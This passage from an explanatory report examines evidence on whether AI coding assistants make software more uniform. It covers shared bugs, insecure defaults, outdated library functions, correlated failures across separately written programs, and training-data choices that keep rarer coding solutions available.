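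Contests with more AI-like comments had more similar programs. For every ten percentage points more programs labelled as having such comments, the average distance between programs was 0.017 lower in wording and 0.009 lower in approach. Both differences were significant, so approaches did appear to narrow in this test, though their effective rank did not change significantly. Contests where people use more AI may also differ in other ways, such as how standard the task is.

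### Delegation as an explanation

Burtch's explanation is that people specify some choices when they ask for code and delegate the rest. A contestant may tell an assistant which algorithm to use but not which random seed to set or how to load the data. Delegated choices converge on the model's defaults, while specified choices still vary from person to person. The breakdown by parts of the code fits this explanation well, because loading and plotting converged and calls to learning algorithms did not.

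The explanation is an inference, because the Kaggle data contain no prompts. The Copilot experiment gives it some indirect support, since participants who devised their own approach produced more distinct ideas per solution than those who let Copilot propose one.

If the explanation is right, convergence in approach should depend on the setting. Burtch expects more convergence in routine work, where there is no leaderboard and a developer may want a fault fixed without caring how. People may also leave the method to the assistant when they think it knows better, which is more likely as assistants improve.

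Programs that share an approach can lose points together, even when each one is sensible. During a Kaggle contest, participants see a public ranking based on part of the test data, while the final ranking uses data they haven't seen. Programs that fit the public part too closely score lower in the final ranking. Across 129 contests, Burtch found larger collective drops where the published programs were more alike. Severe drops were about twice as common in the contests with the most similar programs, although typical contests with similar programs did no worse than typical contests with varied ones. This is weak evidence about the effect of assistants, because almost all the variation was between contests and not over time. Some kinds of task may lead to both similar programs and large drops.

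### Fifty long-lived projects

Marchezan and colleagues studied ordinary software projects. They chose 25 Java and 25 Python projects at random from 912 that had begun before 2021, had at least 1,000 commits and showed traces of coding agents. They compared the projects' code in 2021, 2024 and 2026. For 2024 and 2026, they included only functions added since the previous date.

The researchers compared each function with about 20 others that looked closest to it, because comparing every pair would have taken too much computing. They scored the pairs with two embedding models, CodeBERT and CodeT5, and with CodeBLEU\*, a measure of similarity in wording and structure. The table gives the median similarity across all pairs, with higher numbers meaning more alike.

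| Language and measure | 2021 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java, CodeBERT | 0.326 | 0.282 | 0.324 |
| Java, CodeT5 | 0.535 | 0.472 | 0.506 |
| Java, CodeBLEU\* | 0.225 | 0.188 | 0.212 |
| Python, CodeBERT | 0.328 | 0.290 | 0.392 |
| Python, CodeT5 | 0.494 | 0.448 | 0.544 |
| Python, CodeBLEU\* | 0.139 | 0.146 | 0.151 |

Large projects dominate these figures because they contribute more pairs. Marchezan and colleagues gave each project equal weight in their statistical tests. With this weighting, similarity in Java was significantly lower in both 2024 and 2026 than in 2021 on CodeT5 and CodeBLEU\*, but not on CodeBERT. Similarity in Python did not change significantly on any measure.

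Part of the decline in similarity among Java functions may come from the method. The 2021 code contained about 20,000 functions per project, accumulated over many years, while the later sets contained about 2,000. If one function in 2,000 closely resembles a given function, the larger set holds about ten close matches and the smaller set about one, so the nearest functions look more alike in 2021 even if nobody's habits have changed. The researchers acknowledge this possible bias. It would affect Python too, where it could hide a real increase.

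The sets from 2024 and 2026 are almost equal in size, which makes that comparison fairer. It showed no significant change in either language, though the rise in Python on CodeBLEU\* was close to significant. But both dates fall after ChatGPT's release, so the comparison can only show the effect of moving from early assistants to agents.

A more basic limit is that the study compares functions only within the same project. If all 50 projects replaced their various caches with the same Redis design, the projects would become more alike, but the functions inside each one might not. Similarity within a project mostly reflects how much code the project repeats. One pair that the researchers examined, for instance, was a single operation written twice, once in a project's source folder and once in its tests folder. Marchezan and colleagues define similarity as likeness across projects and over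 time, but they measured it only over time. Their result is evidence against the idea that assistants fill established projects with repetitive code, but it does not show whether separate projects are becoming more alike.

### Do programmers use more libraries?

Daniotti and colleagues, who estimated how many Python functions AI had written, also found the strongest evidence that assistants encourage exploration. They followed about 100,000 American GitHub users and compared each person's output in periods of heavier and lighter AI use. In the 2025 version of the study, moving to 30 percent AI-written functions was associated with 2.2 percent more libraries new to the user and 3.5 percent more new combinations of libraries. According to Corvinus University, the increase in new combinations is 2.7 percent in the published version.

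Some of these combinations were new to the whole dataset, so the increase was not limited to people catching up with others. Daniotti and colleagues found no significant increase in libraries new to the dataset. They conclude that AI widens the range of both individuals and the whole community, and contrast this with the experiment in which AI ideas made individual stories better but the set of stories more alike.

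Programmers can each try more libraries while their programs become more alike. Suppose three programmers each use NumPy and a different specialised library. If an assistant introduces all three to pandas, each has gained a new library, but any two of them now share two libraries instead of one. Counts of library combinations also grow quickly, because each library added to a program forms a new combination with every library already there. In the tests of models, assistants sometimes added NumPy where the reference solution did not need it. The study does not report each library's share of all programs, which is needed for a fuller picture.

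According to Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one third of new software code*, only experienced developers explored more new libraries when using AI. Less experienced developers used AI in 37 percent of their code, compared with 27 percent for experienced ones, but did not benefit significantly. Experienced developers may know enough to ask for something unusual, though the study did not examine their prompts.

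Daniotti and colleagues repeated the analysis on code from before 2022, when any apparent AI use would mostly be a false alarm. They found no significant relationship, but the sample was only about a quarter of the size, and the estimate for combinations new to the user was 0.066, more than half the 0.108 in the main analysis. Some of the main effect could therefore reflect the kind of code that people write when they try something new. The researchers say that their design is not well suited to identifying causes. Their data end in 2024, so they do not cover the coding agents that have spread since.

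### Languages on GitHub

In August 2025, TypeScript became the language with the most monthly contributors on GitHub. TypeScript is a version of JavaScript in which programmers declare what type of data each variable holds. GitHub's *How AI is reshaping developer choice (and Octoverse data proves it)* attributes its rise to a "convenience loop", in which developers prefer languages that assistants handle well. Declared types help assistants because they rule out many errors. InfoQ (2026) adds that the resulting code trains better assistants, as in the feedback loop that Gu and colleagues suggested.

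GitHub sells one of the leading assistants, and its figures do not test this explanation. InfoQ notes that popular web frameworks such as Next.js also began to create new projects in TypeScript by default. According to It's FOSS's *GitHub's 2025 Report Reveals Some Surprising Developer Trends*, TypeScript's contributors grew by 67 percent in a year, Python's by 49 percent and JavaScript's by 25 percent. Together with TypeScript's total of 2.6 million contributors, these figures imply that it led Python by only about 2 percent.

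The result also doesn't match the languages models choose when none is specified. Twist and colleagues found that models overwhelmingly prefer Python, so models' defaults would have favoured Python over TypeScript. Assistants may influence language use more by making the programmer's chosen language easier to work with than by choosing it. This could increase the variety of languages in use. GitHub argues that assistants make difficult languages much easier to use, and gives shell scripting (writing commands that control a computer's operating system) as an example.

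It's FOSS also reports that nearly 80 percent of new projects used one of six languages. This figure covers a single year, so it does not show a trend, and programming was already concentrated in a few languages long before assistants existed.

### New packages and their users

If assistants kept recommending established libraries, programmers might have less reason to publish new ones. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) counts the packages added each month to the public registries from which programmers install libraries. On PyPI, the registry for Python, the number of new packages grew by 26 percent a year before ChatGPT, by 1 percent a year from then to January 2025, and by 23 percent a year after coding agents arrived in February 2025. On the registry for Rust, the three rates were 39, 19 and 123 percent.

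The slowdown after ChatGPT fits the worry about new libraries, but the later acceleration does not. Malo and colleagues do not claim that agents caused the acceleration, and mention spam, changes in registry rules and changes in the population of developers as other possible reasons. The best-fitting date for the turn also differed between registries.

Publishing a package is much easier than persuading people to use it. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* points out that success among open-source projects is highly concentrated, so thousands of new packages can appear without changing what most programs depend on. The evidence on use is thin and mixed. On one popular installer, Bruno, an open-source tool for testing web services, reached 54 percent as many installations as its commercial rival Postman, while AppFlowy, an alternative to the note-taking program Notion, reached only 2.4 percent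 as many as Notion. Bruno also began before ChatGPT. Researchers could test whether new libraries now struggle more by comparing how many of each year's packages had gained a given number of users two years later.

### Why before-and-after comparisons fall short

All of these studies compare code from different times, so other changes over the same period may explain some of the differences. Malo and colleagues found that new questions on Stack Overflow had fallen 99.1 percent below their 2022 level by September 2026, to 986 that month. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole decline to assistants, even though it began years before ChatGPT. Malo and colleagues, like Burtch, allow for earlier trends by extending them forward, which works only if those trends would have continued unchanged.

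The people publishing code also change over time. GitHub gained 13.7 million developer accounts in the first quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 5.9 million a quarter in 2023 and 2024, according to Malo and colleagues. If newcomers prefer different languages, the totals shift even if existing programmers work as before. The comparisons of individuals by Burtch and by Daniotti and colleagues address this problem, though neither includes a randomly chosen group without assistants.

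The answer can also depend on the measure. The Java projects became significantly less similar according to one embedding model but not according to another. Counting concrete choices, such as which library a program imports, avoids this problem but misses differences in design that have no simple label.

### A design that could settle it

Daniotti and colleagues cite field experiments and natural experiments based on the staggered release of Copilot. Those studies measured output, such as the number of commits. The same designs could measure variety if researchers recorded the libraries, algorithms and default values in the finished code.

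Similarity is a property of a group, so the study would have to assign whole teams or companies at random. It would then compare pairs of projects on similar tasks, setting pairs from teams with the assistant against pairs from teams without it. Assigning individuals would blur the difference, because colleagues copy one another's code. With 20 teams on each side there would be 190 pairs per side, but each team would appear in 19 of them, so the analysis would have to treat teams as the independent observations.

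Few companies would now withhold assistants from half their teams, but they could vary what the assistant suggests. For example, it could suggest one of two equally suitable caching libraries by default to half the teams and the other library to the rest, while following any explicit request. Researchers would keep the prompts and check the finished projects. If projects become more alike because teams leave choices to the assistant, teams that don't name a library should mostly end up with their assigned default, while teams that name one should be unaffected. The difference between the two halves would measure how much the assistant's default affects the finished software. Checking the same teams' new projects a year after the experiment would show whether using the default had become a habit.

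## When the common pattern is wrong and a rarer one is right

When two caching libraries suit a project equally well, it matters little which one an assistant suggests. Suggesting the common pattern does harm when a rarer one would have been better, which can happen for three reasons. The common pattern may contain a mistake that many programmers make. It may have been right when they wrote it but become wrong since, because a library changed or attackers learned to exploit it. Or it may suit most projects but not the one the programmer is working on.

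The damage lasts longest when the common, wrong version and the rarer, correct one both pass a project's ordinary tests. The programmer then has no reason to look for the better version, and training that rewards passing tests rewards both equally, so it doesn't correct the model's preference for the common one.

### A shuffle that passes its tests

A program that shuffles cards should make every order equally likely. A common faulty version goes through the deck and swaps each card with one chosen at random from the whole deck. With three cards, it makes three choices among three cards, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 equally likely paths. Three cards have six possible orders, and 27 is not divisible by 6, so some orders must come up more often than others. The table shows the result for cards that start in the order ABC.

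| Final order | Paths that lead to it | Probability | Fair probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACB, BAC or BCA | 5 each | 18.5% each | 16.7% each |
| ABC, CAB or CBA | 4 each | 14.8% each | 16.7% each |

The correct method, the Fisher-Yates shuffle, chooses each card's partner only from that card and the ones after it. With three cards, the first step has three options, the second has two and the last has one, so there are six paths. Each leads to a different order, with a probability of exactly one in six.

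The faulty shuffle is uneven for any deck of more than two cards. With n cards, it has nⁿ paths and n × (n − 1) × … × 1 possible orders. The number of orders is a multiple of n − 1, which shares no factor with n, so the paths can't divide evenly among the orders.

A typical test checks that the shuffled deck still contains every card once, and both versions pass it. A test that counted how often each of the six orders came up would need about 1,000 shuffles to detect the fault four times out of five. Python's built-in shuffle function uses the correct method, so calling it avoids the problem.

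### Mistakes that people and models share

Early code models often repeated programmers' mistakes. Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, collected 16,899 bugs that Java developers had later fixed by changing a single statement. They gave each model the code that came before the bug and checked whether its continuation matched the bug or the fix. Codex, an early OpenAI model with the same name as the current agent, reproduced the bug 4,452 times and the fix 2,267 times. Its other 10,180 continuations matched neither. When the researchers checked a sample of 401 by hand, about 90 percent were wrong.

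Codex made two mistakes for every correct statement in these tests, but every test came from a place where a person had already gone wrong, so the ratio doesn't apply to its code in general. The result shows that code that leads a person into a mistake tends to lead a model into the same one. The mistakes Codex repeated were also harder for people to notice. Developers typically made 265 commits before fixing one of them, compared with 106 for the bugs where Codex wrote the fix.

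Adding a comment that described the next step narrowed the gap to 5,329 mistakes and 5,149 fixes. Another model had written these comments from the corrected code, so they revealed part of the answer. But even comments based on the faulty code lowered the ratio of mistakes to fixes from about 2 to about 1.6.

Some recent agents still share mistakes. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had agents write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Among other things, the program has to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. For points at (0, 0), (8, 0) and (4, 2), the circle through all three has a radius of 5, while a circle of radius 4 centred on (4, 0) also contains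 them. If the limit is 4.5, the faulty program wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

Every version in the main experiment had already passed 200 random tests. The researchers then ran each one on a million random inputs, and groups of versions failed together on about 420 of them. A program with that failure rate has a 92 percent chance of passing the initial 200 tests. However, 27 of the 48 versions made no errors, including all 11 written by OpenAI's Codex agent.

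Models can also avoid a mistake that is common among people. Almeida and colleagues compared model-written programs with programs that people had submitted to a contest site before AI assistants existed. One problem gives two whole numbers and asks for the longest chain of calculations that starts from any number between them. On 3,725 of the 5,000 tests, about 43 percent of the human programs failed, compared with about 2.5 percent of those by commercial models. The tests use first numbers up to 100 and second numbers up to 50, and the first is larger in exactly 3,725 of the 5,000 possible pairs. Many people therefore probably assumed that the smaller number always comes first.

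Commercial models wrote a smaller share of faulty programs than people do. The problem is well known, so the models may have learned from discussions of its trap, and post-training also favours code that works. The smaller open models in the study lacked these advantages and did poorly on the same tests.

On another problem, about the prime factors of large products, the commercial models did much worse than people. On 98 of the 99 tests, more than a fifth of the models' programs failed, compared with only four tests for people's programs. Almeida and colleagues suspect that the models had trouble with the exact output format. In both problems, how often people made a mistake was a poor guide to how often the commercial models made it.

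### Insecure defaults

A missing security check seldom breaks a feature, so ordinary tests rarely reveal it. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) had Claude Code (running Opus 4.6) and Codex (running GPT-5.4) each build the same web application three times on each of two web frameworks. Six successive prompts asked for features such as login, file uploads and search, but left most security choices open. Ong and Vikati then ran 33 scripted tests on the finished code, 25 for requirements in the prompts and 8 for protections the prompts did not mention.

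The agents avoided one of the best-known mistakes, storing passwords in a form that is easy to read or guess. Claude Code used the bcrypt library in all six of its sessions, and Codex used secure functions built into the programming language. All 12 applications also stopped users from reaching files outside the permitted folder. But none limited repeated login attempts, so an attacker could keep guessing passwords, and only three rejected the password "a". None sent browsers any of the three security settings that the tests looked for. Automatic code scanners reported no problems in any of the 12.

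The web framework made more difference than the agent. On FastAPI, a Python framework, the two agents passed 96 and 92 percent of the tests of stated requirements. On Next.js, a JavaScript framework, they averaged 73 and 75 percent, and individual runs ranged from 56 to 92. The exact averages are uncertain because there were only three runs per combination of agent and framework. Ong and Vikati attribute about half of the gap between frameworks to protections that FastAPI provides automatically. A widely used component with a safe default protects people who never thought about the risk, so here convergence on a popular tool helps.

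Recent models look much worse on a larger benchmark. For *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) took 150 vulnerabilities in real software and removed the code around each one. They asked six models to rewrite the missing code at three scales, from single functions to large parts of a project, and described only what the code should do. In one case, the original program built a system command in a way that let an attacker insert other commands. The models were told the command's purpose and had to decide how to run it safely.

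Between 73.6 and 91.3 percent of the solutions worked, depending on the model. Claude Fable 5 did best, with code that both worked and was secure in 25.1 percent of tasks. The other models managed this in 16.4 to 24.7 percent. The models almost never avoided weaknesses that depended on a policy missing from the instructions. But every task came from a place where human developers had left a vulnerability, and the researchers favoured difficult cases. The figures therefore don't measure how often the models write insecure code in everyday work, and the study does not show whether people given the same instructions would do better.

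Agents also copy insecure patterns from the project they are working on. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 20 pairs of tasks in well-known C and C++ projects. In both tasks of a pair, the agent had to write the same missing code, but similar code elsewhere in the project was secure in one task and insecure in the other. The insecure code typically lacked a check that data fit into the memory set aside for them. The share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower on average when the similar code was insecure.

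The effect was much smaller when the agents wrote a new web application next to unrelated ones. Compared with having no other applications nearby, insecure ones lowered the share of correct and secure solutions by 3.4 percentage points, while secure ones raised it. Agents therefore follow the insecure practices in nearby code as well as its names and formats.

When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own insecure solutions, the agents identified the vulnerability in 69.9 percent of cases. When asked why they had chosen those solutions, they pointed to similar code elsewhere in 76.5 percent of cases. A general instruction to be careful about security reduced the copying but did not stop it, and an instruction to follow the existing style increased it. As with algorithms, a model may be able to identify the better option and still not use it until someone asks. A separate request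 to review the finished code for vulnerabilities is an easy way to use that ability.

Different agents also tend to leave similar security gaps. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* reports a test in which agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google built the same two applications. Ten kinds of vulnerability appeared repeatedly across agents and tasks. The scans came from a code-review product whose maker, DryRun, benefits from finding problems. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) describes an older study in which researchers formally checked 331,000 C programs by nine models and found at least 62 percent of them vulnerable, with little difference between the models. Sun and colleagues note that newer models produce fewer vulnerabilities but still leave some.

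### Functions that have gone out of date

Library developers often mark an old function as deprecated, meaning that it still works but programmers should use its replacement. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) explains that training data contain both functions, so a model can keep suggesting the old one long after it was deprecated.

Old code can outnumber new code for years. Suppose programmers write 1,000 files a year with an old function for ten years, then all switch to a new one at once. A year later, the new function appears in 1,000 of 11,000 files, or 9 percent. A model that copied these shares without bias would still use the old function ten times out of eleven, and it would take another nine years for the two to become equally common.

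Measured rates are lower than that but still high. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites earlier tests on eight Python libraries, in which 25 to 38 percent of the models' relevant function calls were deprecated. In another test, which required code for a particular library version, leading models succeeded 48 to 51 percent of the time.

The problem persists in later models. *LibEvoBench* (2026), which tested models including GPT-5.1, found that scores fell from a library's oldest releases to its newest. Models' training cutoff dates did not explain the decline. A likely reason is that less code exists for recent releases, though the benchmark did not test this. Telling a model which version the project used did not help, but describing the function it needed raised scores by 10 to 20 points. The models answered from memory and without extended reasoning. Coding agents that can read documentation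 and run their code should do better, as Willison's experience with new libraries suggests.

Running the code catches a function that no longer exists, but it may not catch a deprecated one that still works. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) tested models on updating programs to suit a different version of a library. The best method succeeded on 80.5 percent of tasks when any working function counted, but on only 50 percent when deprecated functions counted as failures. The programs that account for this difference pass their tests today but may stop working after a later update.

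An outdated function can be the correct one when a project has to stay on an old version of a library because another component depends on that version. A function that most recent code uses can fail in such a project. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) therefore runs generated programs under both old and new versions of a library.

### One flaw in many programs

Even a good choice can cause harm if everyone makes it, because a fault in a shared component affects all its users at once. Axios, a JavaScript library for sending web requests, has roughly 83 million downloads a week. Ong and Vikati recount that on March 31, 2026, an attacker took over its lead maintainer's account and published two versions containing software that lets outsiders control a computer. A security company flagged them within six minutes. Developers who used Axios had made a reasonable choice, and no test of their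 own code would have warned them.

Suppose 100 services each depend on a library with a 1 percent chance of a serious flaw in a given year. If they all use the same library, there is a 1 percent chance that all 100 fail together. If they divide equally among ten libraries with the same risk, there is almost a 10 percent chance that at least ten services fail, but practically no chance that all 100 do. On average, one service a year fails in both cases, but with variety some services keep working and can take over from the others. However, a popular library may carry a lower risk because more users report its faults.

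An assistant can also spread a flaw by writing the same faulty code in many projects, even if they share no library. Developers can fix a shared library and release an update for everyone who uses it, but the owner of each separate copy has to find and fix the flaw individually. In two of its six sessions in the security test, Codex wrote its own code for login tokens, the signed pieces of text that prove who a user is. One version compared signatures in a way that could in theory help an attacker guess them.

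### Do separately written programs fail together?

Safety engineers sometimes have several teams write the same program and choose the output by majority vote. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this idea with 27 student programmers, who worked separately on the missile specification that Ron and colleagues later gave to agents. The students' programs failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would predict, so programmers were making shared mistakes long before AI assistants existed. The students' programs had higher error rates than the agents' programs, but Shape of Code's *reliability via n version programming* (2026) points out that later studies with human programmers also had much lower error rates, so the use of students may explain the difference.

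Ron and colleagues varied the agent, the model and the programming language, but at least two versions still failed on the same input 429 times in a million, compared with about 115 if failures had been independent. Majority voting among three versions reduced the average number of failures to 131 inputs, from 387 for a single version. More than half of the 387 came from one very poor version, which any two sound versions would outvote. Voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three share, and the worst groups failed on 419 inputs.

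Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, ran a broader test with 12 models, 224 contest problems and five programming languages. Single programs were fully correct 88 percent of the time, and groups of five that voted were correct 91 percent of the time. That gain was only 44 percent of what independent failures would have produced, and the figure was 24 percent when all five programs came from the same model. Asking the same assistant for several versions is thus a weak safeguard. Using different models is better, but even the best pairing did not beat the strongest model working alone.

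Programs that fail on different inputs can still share a fault. Nogueira and colleagues read roughly 650 partly correct programs to find out why they failed. On one problem about how values are arranged on a grid, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same error of relying on totals, such as the grid's size, instead of the arrangement. The strongest models avoided some faults that were common among the others. The study did not include the largest commercial models, so it may overstate how much current models have in common.

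Almeida and colleagues paired programs so that one could be right when the other failed. If failures were independent, two programs that each fail on one input in 10,000 would together be 10,000 times as reliable as one alone. On the number-chain problem, pairs of human-written programs with that failure rate were 168 times as reliable as a single program, pairs of model-written programs about 3,300 times, and mixed pairs about 6,300 times.

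Model-written pairs lost their advantage on a second problem, about whether one number divides another. The researchers compared programs that failed on one input in 100,000. If failures were independent, pairing two such programs would reduce the failure rate by a factor of 100,000. The factor was 212 for human pairs, 119 for model pairs and 407 for mixed pairs. Almeida and colleagues warn that such estimates are unreliable for very dependable programs, because a single kind of fault can account for most of the few remaining failures.

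Pairs that mixed human and model programs did best in most comparisons because people and models found different inputs difficult. Engineers of critical systems therefore have a practical reason to keep some code written by people without an assistant. The human programs in this study predate assistants, so the benefit may shrink as programmers learn from them.

### Working out why a practice is rare

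A programmer who knows a less common alternative can ask why few people use it. It may be worse, it may be new, or few projects may need it, and each explanation has to be checked differently.

To find out whether a rare practice is worse than the common one, the programmer should compare them in the conditions where they are most likely to differ, which ordinary tests often leave out. For a shuffle, that means counting how often each order comes up. For a cache, it means running the service in two processes, and for a login page, sending twenty wrong passwords in a row. If the rare practice does no better in any situation that will arise in the project, the common one is the sensible choice. Home-made code for login tokens, for example, is usually rare for a good reason.

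Release dates and changelogs show whether a rare practice is new. Its share of projects started in the past year is more informative than its share of all public code, which includes many years of older habits. If the recent share is much higher, the practice is rare overall mostly because it is new. Users have also had less time to find the faults in a new tool, so a team may have reason to wait if failure would do serious harm.

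If the practice suits only a few projects, the programmer can identify what makes the case unusual, such as a strict time limit or a need to share data between processes, and look at what similar projects use. Python's general popularity is weak evidence that it suits a trading platform that must react very quickly.

Sometimes none of these explanations fits. Limiting login attempts is an old, simple protection that almost every public login page needs, yet neither agent added it in any of the 12 sessions. When an assistant leaves out a protection like this, that isn't evidence against using it, and the programmer should ask for it by name.

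## Training choices that keep rarer solutions available

A programmer can ask for a missing protection only if they know it exists. The company that builds the model can act earlier, because it chooses the training code, example answers, rewards and the tests it uses to judge each new version. Most published experiments on these choices measure whether the model's code works. Few also measure how varied the code is, and even fewer check whether the model picks the right method for the case, so the evidence for some remedies is indirect.

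### Selecting code by popularity

GitHub users can mark a project with a star, and some developers of code models have used stars as a sign of quality. *What's in a GitHub Star?* (2018) reports that 73 percent of surveyed developers considered the number of stars before using or contributing to a project. Training only on starred projects therefore biases the data towards popular code before training begins.

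*SantaCoder* (Ben Allal, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of keeping only files from projects with at least five stars, which removed about 69 percent of the training data. The models were small, with 1.1 billion parameters, and trained on Python, Java and JavaScript. The filtered model did worse on two standard benchmarks in all three languages, and its chance of solving a problem at least once in 100 attempts was 3 to 6 percentage points lower than the unfiltered model's. When filling in a missing line of Java, it produced the exact line 54 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for the unfiltered model. The gap opened early in training, which suggests that the smaller amount of data was not the only cause.

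*OpenCoder* (2024) repeated the experiment with models of 1.5 billion parameters and got the same result. The filtered model had a lower training loss, meaning it predicted its own training code better. *OpenCoder* suggests that starred code is of higher quality but less diverse. Less diverse code is easier to predict, so a developer who chose by training loss would have picked the worse model. Neither study measured how varied the models' solutions were, so the experiments show that unpopular projects contain code worth learning from, but not that the finished models retain rare techniques.

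Later developers have used stars more narrowly. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes a dataset that uses stars and forks (copies of a project that other people develop further) only to choose which of several near-identical files to keep. In *UltraData-Code* (2026), Tu, Zhao and colleagues also rank near-identical files by stars, and they keep every file that has no close match, regardless of how popular its project is.

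Tu and colleagues then select a smaller set of code with models that score each file for algorithmic content and quality. A small model further trained on 10 billion tokens of the selected code solved 7.8 percentage points more of the problems in one benchmark than it did after training on the same amount of unselected code. Selection of this kind could still remove unusual code. Tu and colleagues set the cutoff for algorithmic content so that it discards at most a fifth of the files their labels mark as devoted to algorithms. If the scoring models give lower marks to unfamiliar styles, the discarded files will include more than their share of rare techniques. The study did not test whether this happens.

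### Removing copies

Public code contains many near-identical files, and model developers usually remove most of them. A common method splits each file into overlapping runs of five tokens, then divides the number of runs two files share by the total number of distinct runs across them. Files that score above about 0.7 are grouped together. Ben Allal and colleagues found that stricter removal of this kind improved their models by 1 to 4 points.

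Removing copies also changes each solution's share of the training data. Suppose 100 projects contain a copy of one template that uses Redis, and 10 projects each contain a separately written dictionary cache. Redis has 91 percent of these files. If the model's developer keeps one file from each group of copies, Redis has one file out of eleven, or 9 percent. Tu and colleagues keep about half of each group, which would leave Redis with 83 percent. The right share depends on why the 100 projects have the template. If each team compared caches and then chose it, the copies are evidence in its favour, but if they all started from the same example project, the copies reflect little more than one decision.

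Removing duplicate files individually can also break up a project, so the model never sees how its parts fit together. *DeepSeek-Coder* (2024) therefore removes duplicate projects instead. *OpenCoder* compared the two methods on 485 million Python files. Removal by project left three times as many tokens, but the model trained on them did clearly worse on both benchmarks, probably because about two thirds of the remaining text still had a near-copy elsewhere.

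### Newer code and human-written code

Some developers now train on a project's whole history instead of only its latest state. In *Git History Is a Pangenome*, Chopra (2026) measured how a widely used script for removing duplicates handles this data. In a typical project, all versions of all files add up to 19 times the size of the current code. The script groups similar versions of a file and keeps whichever comes first in its input, regardless of date. It kept the current version of only 52 percent of files in a random sample of projects and 40 percent in a set of mature ones.

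Sorting the versions newest first raised both figures to 94 percent and added almost no extra text. This should help with outdated functions, because old versions of a file still call them. Chopra did not train models on either set, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Preferring the newest version of a file makes the training data more likely to include code written by an assistant, a drawback that Chopra does not discuss. If a person wrote a file in 2021 and an agent rewrote it in 2026, this rule keeps the agent's version and discards the person's. A developer who wants to train on less output from earlier models would often prefer the older version.

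If model developers store each project's full history, they don't have to choose permanently between recent and older code. Git, the system that stores most projects, records versions so compactly that a typical project's full history takes up only 2.6 times the space of its current code, according to Chopra. Developers could train mostly on recent versions and add older, human-written ones where they suspect variety has fallen. Tu and colleagues archive each project's dates and source, which helps, but they store only its latest version.

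Dates separate human code from AI code better than detectors do, since code from before 2022 is almost entirely human. Dates don't help with libraries released since then, because there may be little human code that uses them. Excluding every file that shows signs of an assistant would also discard a lot of working code. Model developers could instead give those files less weight, which fits the finding that adding synthetic data to the human originals does less harm than replacing them.

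### More weight for rare languages

A developer can also change how often each kind of file appears in training. For example, they can raise each language's share to a power below 1 and rescale the results to add up to 1. This is the conformity rule with an exponent that favours rarer choices. In the GitHub counts that Gu and colleagues used, Python has about 154 well-known projects for every one in Erlang. An exponent of 0.5 reduces the ratio to about 12 to 1.

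The model would then see each Erlang file about 12 times as often as each Python file, and repetition has drawbacks. Chopra cites research in which repeating a dataset helped less after roughly four passes, and another experiment in which repeating 0.1 percent of the training data 100 times made a model perform like one half its size. Weighting can therefore help a language with a moderate amount of code, such as Rust, more than one with almost none.

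Translating code into a rarer language adds new training examples instead of repeating old ones. A language model can rewrite a tested Python function in Racket, and the developer keeps the result if it passes the same tests. The tests are easier to translate than the function because they mostly consist of inputs and expected outputs. MultiPL-E, the benchmark that Ben Allal and colleagues used, automatically converts the tests of two Python benchmarks into 18 other languages. But a translated program tends to keep the structure of the original. A model that learned Racket this way might pass more tests but write Python-style loops where Racket programmers prefer recursion, losing some of the practices that make the language worth choosing.

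### Examples and preferences

After pre-training, developers choose the example answers a model learns from. To counter outdated habits, *OpenCoder* used a language model to write questions and answers from the current documentation of commonly used Python libraries. About 110,000 of these examples went into the final stage of example-based training. The published comparison tests whole training stages, so it doesn't isolate the effect of these examples. Because the method starts from libraries that are already popular, it can teach a model the current way to use NumPy but doesn't introduce little-known alternatives.

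*Spectrum Tuning* (2025) trains a model on questions that people answered in many different ways, and teaches it to reproduce the full range of answers. Ordinary example-based training often gives the model one good answer per question. Programming contest sites have suitable data for code, because many people have submitted correct programs for the same problem.

For preference training, Xiao and colleagues propose a remedy for the collapse of minority preferences that they call preference matching. It replaces the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model with a bonus for answers that the model gives rarely, so that training maximises the average of

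r(y) − ln π(y)

where r is the reward model's score for answer y and π(y) is the probability that the model gives that answer. The best solution makes π(y) proportional to e^(r(y)), which is exactly the raters' distribution. A 60 percent preference among raters therefore stays at 60 percent in the model's answers instead of growing. In experiments with two families of open models, a practical version of the method matched the reward model's preferences 29 to 41 percent better than standard training did.

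A second approach builds variety into the comparisons themselves. DivPO, a method that Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, used for comparison, takes several good answers to one prompt and marks the most unusual as the preferred one. It marks the least unusual answer as the rejected one. Li and colleagues' own method, Darling, belongs to reinforcement learning and multiplies two scores:

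reward = quality × diversity

An answer's diversity score is the share of the model's other answers to the same prompt that differ from it in meaning, as judged by a trained classifier. If two of four jokes about programming use the same pun, those two each score 2/3 and the other two score 1.

The table shows results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on general requests, not code. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which another language model preferred the Llama model's answers to a reference model's, adjusted for answer length.

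| Training | Win rate | Distinct answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| Quality reward only | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 4.34 |
| Darling | 55.2% | 5.49 |

DivPO kept most of the variety but lost some quality, while Darling improved both. Li and colleagues attribute the gain in quality to the model trying more kinds of answers and so finding more good ones. But on a separate set of difficult prompts, the model trained with Darling won slightly less often than the one trained for quality alone (31.1 against 33.9 percent), a difference within the margin of error.

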